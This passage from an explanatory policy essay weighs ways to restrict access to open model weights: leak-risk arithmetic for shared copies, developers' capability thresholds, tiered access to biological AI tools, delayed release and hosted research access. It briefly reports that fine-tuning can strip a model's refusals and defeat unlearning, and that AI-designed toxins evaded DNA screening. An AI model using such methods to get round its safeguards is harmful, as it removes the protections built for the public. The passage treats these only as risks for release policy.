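The same paperwork could cover weights. A university would sign once, and a letter for each model would name the researcher responsible and the computers that hold the files. The terms would have to be much stricter than those of the OpenMTA, which lets recipients pass samples on. UK Biobank, which collected samples from 500,000 volunteers, is a better guide for those terms. According to Nielsen and colleagues, it reviews whether a project is scientifically valid and in the public interest, and whether the applicant can store the material securely. Successful applicants pay a fee and cannot transfer their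 rights to anyone else. UK Biobank approved 267 projects between 2012 and 2016, a respectable number for a research resource but far fewer than the 170,000 models that developers have built on Qwen.

Meta tried vetted access in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared with that customer. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked copy had a watermark. A watermark can help a developer identify who leaked the files, but it cannot undo the leak.

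The risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose that each has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in any year, through theft, carelessness or a disgruntled employee. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

With 200 recipients, it is about 87%. Even the group of 20 would have a 63% chance of a leak over five years.

After a single leak, the agreement still binds everyone who signed it, but not the people who download the leaked copy. Laboratories that kept to the agreement would go on paying to guard a file that criminals already had. The developer could cut off the leaker and ask hosting sites to remove copies. It would then have to assess the model as if it had published the weights.

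Sending out files therefore makes sense only when there are few recipients and the harm from a leaked model would be serious but not disastrous. For riskier models, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) suggests that approved users work with the weights on protected servers that block export. This removes most of the places where a leak could start, but users lose the independence that makes many of them want the weights.

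### Thresholds for restricting a model

Most models are fairly harmless, so vetting everyone who wants to use one would be wasteful. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes restricting access more tightly as systems become more capable and dangerous. People could use deliberately limited models anonymously but would have to register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use models at or near the frontier. This would end the current practice of letting anyone download near-frontier models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the frontier.

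Several large developers have published thresholds for dangerous abilities. The table gives versions from 2025, which the companies revise from time to time.

| Developer | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat, or automates whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Safeguards before release |
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon | Stronger filters, and stronger protection of the weights against theft |
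| Meta, "high" risk | The model gives significant help towards a catastrophic attack | No release until Meta has reduced the risk |
| Meta, "critical" risk | The model would uniquely make such an attack possible | Development stops |

The OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds mainly determine which safeguards a hosted model needs. Once those safeguards are in place, either company can still sell access to the model. A developer that publishes weights cannot rely on filters or account bans, so the same ability is more dangerous in an open model.

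The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, concludes that open weights need a lower threshold. It would judge a model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning. Developers could publish a model in the green zone, where the risk is acceptable even if the model's refusals are removed. In the yellow zone, they would release it in stages or only to approved users, and in the red zone they would suspend release. The framework leaves the exact boundaries for open weights to a "holistic judgment" that also considers how well society can withstand an attack. This is realistic, but it gives a lot of discretion to a developer under commercial pressure.

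Nobody has measured how much lower the threshold should be. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes that open weights create exactly twice the exposure of a public hosted service for each of the five types of attacker it considers. It lists the measurements needed to replace its assumptions, such as how often identity checks accept the wrong person. A uniform factor of two is hard to believe, because a beginner whose requests a hosted model always refuses gains far more from open weights than a state laboratory that could train its own model.

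### Managed access to biological models

The most detailed proposals for tiers concern AI models that design or predict biological sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on outside controls. Carter and Butchello's framework, written for the non-profit NTI, sorts the models into four levels. At every level above the first, the rules are looser for users of a hosted version than for recipients of the full model.

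| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene therapy virus that escape existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
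| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new experiments | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to use it |

The checks become more demanding at each level. At level 2, the host confirms the applicant's e-mail address and affiliation. At level 3, it might hold a video call or inspect a passport, and look for publications. At level 4, it reads project plans and may contact a colleague of the applicant. DNA synthesis companies often go further for dangerous orders and ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

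This scheme still uses licences. Carter and Butchello would allow an MIT licence at level 1. At level 2, recipients could share the model only with other legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they could not share it at all. They suggest that recipients at the upper levels sign the terms instead of clicking to accept them. These terms are more likely to work than the use clauses in ordinary open licences, because the host knows every recipient and can refuse future access.

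The proposal is stricter than developers' current practice. Evo 2, the DNA model whose weights anyone can download, resembles the example at level 2, and later laboratory work with related models might move it to a higher level. Google DeepMind already has two tiers of access for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. Commercial interests explain at least part of that arrangement, so it does not show that the company thinks the weights are dangerous.

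*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for users, because they already vet the people they hire and review their experiments. A model's host would struggle to infer a stranger's intentions from their queries. Most designs are also useless until someone tests them in a laboratory, so serious users are usually affiliated with an institution. Independent biologists and community laboratories would find it harder to get an institution to vouch for them.

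Vetting can still fail. *BioTIER* (2026) warns that users may share login details, impostors may fake an identity, and confirming who someone is does not reveal what they intend. The last problem is the hardest. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory who had authorised access to the bacterium. A scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this. Even so, an insider who planned such an attack would pass every check in the table.

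### Delayed release

A patent delays free use for about twenty years, then expires by law. Kahl and colleagues list the patents on green fluorescent protein that GE Healthcare once licensed, the last of which expired in 2017. Laboratories can now share the protein without worrying about those patents. The delay was meant to reward the inventors, and the protein's safety did not change during it. A delay in releasing model weights would instead be meant to give other people time to prepare.

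OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages during 2019. In February it published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy.

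Old weights keep all their abilities, and users can get more from them as fine-tuning methods, software tools and hardware improve. Within weeks of the LLaMA leak, programmers had the smallest version running on laptops. A model that passed its tests in January could therefore fail the same tests two years later, even if its weights had not changed.

Two other things can make a late release less dangerous than an early one. Defences may improve, which reduces the harm the model can do, or someone may release the weights of a stronger model, which leaves attackers little use for the older one. The stronger model lowers only the marginal risk of releasing the older one, while the total danger rises because everyone can now use the stronger model. A stronger closed model does not make the older one less useful to attackers in the same way, since its supplier can watch for misuse and an attacker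 may prefer a weaker model that nobody monitors. A developer deciding whether its old weights have become harmless should therefore compare them mainly with other open weights.

Defences against software attacks can improve much faster than defences against biological ones. Engineers can fix a software flaw in days once they know about it, and they can use the model itself to look for flaws before attackers get it. Z.ai gave security partners this head start with GLM-5.3. The framework that Z.ai helped to write cites the release as a good example, so Z.ai is partly praising its own work. A head start of a few months would achieve little in biology, because governments need years to make DNA screening compulsory and a vaccine protects against only a small number of diseases.

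A condition is a better trigger for release than a date. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from a US company that publishes its own models, addresses both whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a memorandum that a developer could write for each release decision. It would estimate each group's chance of gaining the capability in question with and without a release, give the evidence, and state what would justify reconsidering the decision. New weights from foreign developers, a sharp fall in the cost of running models, or a failure to build promised defences should each prompt a review.

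No law currently requires a developer to publish model weights once its conditions for release are met. A patent holder cannot extend a patent because it is profitable, but a developer could keep finding reasons to delay release. To prevent this, the developer could deposit the weights and the written conditions with an independent body that decides when defenders are ready, although that body's copy would be a target for theft.

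### Opening everything except the weights

Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and the people who build it. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Opening any component helps some people but also creates risks.

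Nobel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hits a woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators would need the training data to find out whether the car had learned from enough similar scenes, the logs to see whether it had detected her, and the weights to study how it made its decisions. They could learn much of this from the logs and data without a public release of the weights. But logs can expose personal information, and published safety tools can help the people they are meant to stop. For example, makers of fake videos can test their videos against an open detector until it no longer flags them.

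Withholding the weights also achieves little if outsiders can easily recreate them. Carter and Butchello note that anyone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent. Nearly no one could afford the computing for a frontier language model, but many biological models are small enough for a university to train. For these models, restricting the data may be more useful, as *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes. Approved researchers would work with the most hazardous data inside a secure computing system, and someone would check their results before the results left the system.

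Researchers studying a model may need to see its internal activity, as Soligo and Turner's team did. A host could give them that access without handing over the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US government-funded project, already lets researchers run experiments on the internals of models that stay on its servers. Those models have open weights, but the same method could work for closed ones if their owners agreed. A company that publishes its code and test results but withholds this access can still prevent outsiders from checking its most important claims.

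Evaluations can also be partly open. Microsoft researchers showed that AI-designed toxins could get past DNA screening, and they published the finding in *Science*. They share the data and tools most useful for exploiting this weakness only with approved people, through a tiered access system they run with the biosecurity organisation IBBIS.

The G7 (2026), a group of seven large democracies, has tried to standardise the vocabulary of AI openness. Its digital ministers approved *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* in Paris on 29 May, after a three-month partnership with the Open Source Initiative. The non-binding document recommends four labels.

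| Label | What the developer releases |
|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for running and training the model, and all the training data, under an open source licence |
| Open Source AI | The same, except that a detailed description can replace data that the developer cannot legally or technically share |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code for running the model, under an open source licence |
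| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code for running the model, under a licence that restricts use |

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo would be labelled Weights Available AI, and DeepSeek V4-Pro would be labelled Open Weights AI. The labels should make it harder for companies to exaggerate how open their models are, but they are little help with decisions about safety. All four labels assume that the weights are public, so a developer that shares data, test results and hosted research access but keeps the weights private gets no label. The labels also don't indicate what a model can do, so a harmless model and a dangerous one could both be Open Weights AI. The ministers acknowledge dual-use concerns but leave the risks to future work.

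### A model that passes in hacking and fails in biology

Suppose a company has trained a language model called Heron. Before release, the company's testers fine-tune Heron as an attacker would, using the method Wallace and colleagues used on gpt-oss. Heron passes the hacking test because it adds nothing to what people can already do with open models, but it fails the biology test because it gives beginners substantial help with making a known pathogen.

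Under a repository agreement, the company might send Heron to 20 laboratories that work on vaccines. The laboratories could use its knowledge of biology, and the company would have a list of everyone with a copy. But on the invented figures above, the chance of a leak would be about 18% each year, and a leak would make the dangerous ability permanently public. A bank that wanted Heron only for programming would not get a copy.

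Under hazard tiers, Heron belongs in the tier for its worst result. The company cannot publish only the ability that passed, because both abilities are in the same weights. Removing the biology afterwards would be risky. The Z.ai and Concordia framework reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making models forget. The company could instead train a second version without the dangerous papers, attack it in the same way and publish it if it passes. The bank could then download the second version, while vaccine researchers used the first on protected servers. The extra training run could be very expensive for a large model. Filtering the data before the first run would be much cheaper.

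A delay would help if Heron had failed the hacking test, because engineers could use the time to fix the flaws the test found. For biology, the company might promise to publish once the law requires all DNA suppliers to screen orders and independent tests show that the screening works. That could take years, and a skilled attacker might still evade the screening. If a rival published a model with the same biological abilities first, withholding Heron would achieve less, but Heron would still not be safe.

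If the company kept the weights private but released other components, it could offer Heron to the public as a hosted service with a filter on biology questions. It could also publish most of its code and the results of both tests, but it should withhold the biology papers it collected and the exact prompts that produced dangerous answers. Safety researchers could apply to study Heron's internals on the company's servers.

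These measures work well together. The best plan is probably to publish the filtered version, host the original, give a few biologists fuller access and set the conditions for reviewing the decision. That is more work than publishing a file with a licence, and a small developer might not have the resources for it.

### Objections from supporters of open weights

Supporters of open weights object that all of these arrangements give somebody the power to refuse. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, denies this in *Our position on open-weights models* and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Most supporters of openness could accept that view, but they would not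 want a competitor to decide which capabilities are dangerous.

Gatekeepers can also abuse what they learn about users. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists might be reluctant to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. The best reply is to have a body that does not sell models set the thresholds, publish its criteria, give written reasons for refusals and hear appeals. It should not collect users' names for models that pass. People who think nobody should have the power to restrict access would still object, but governments already restrict access to anthrax.

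The effect on poorer countries is harder to judge. Carter and Butchello admit that tests of legitimacy often favour established, wealthy institutions, particularly over newer and poorer ones in the Global South. Several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, rather than automated checks, to review applications. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, faces the same problem with a biological AI system it is developing. CEPI plans to set clear, objective criteria in advance, and discussed the system at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026.

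Hosted access can reach more people than released weights, since few universities anywhere have the servers or staff to run a large model. But a foreign government can cut it off. After the US government told Anthropic in June to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might offer a way round the restriction, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Countries outside the scheme would have good reason to keep downloading Chinese models. Regional institutions could hold their own protected copies, so that no single government controlled the supply. On the earlier figures, adding ten such institutions to the original 20 recipients would raise the annual chance of a leak from 18% to 26%, which seems worth accepting for all but the most dangerous models.

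Finally, supporters argue that restricting a model is pointless when rivals release similar ones anyway, and there is some evidence for this. In November 2024, a few months after Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that companies could use freely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, in which rival open models did about as well on practical biology questions, so withholding gpt-oss would have done little to limit access to such capabilities. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that, according to researchers, China's use of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

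A delay can still be worthwhile. In the invented figures used earlier for marginal risk, releasing a frontier model caused $50 million a year in biological harm. If a rival would publish an equivalent in six months, waiting would prevent at most $25 million of that harm. The developer has to weigh that against six months of lost benefits and whatever defenders could do with the time.

The argument about rivals also weakens as more of them set limits. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, Moonshot says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and on 4 December DeepSeek published its own conditions for opening weights, as TechNode reports. These steps are voluntary, and the companies could reverse them. Shared thresholds would be firmer and would help prevent the gradual build-up of risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about, if Chinese and American developers both accept them and let outsiders run the tests.
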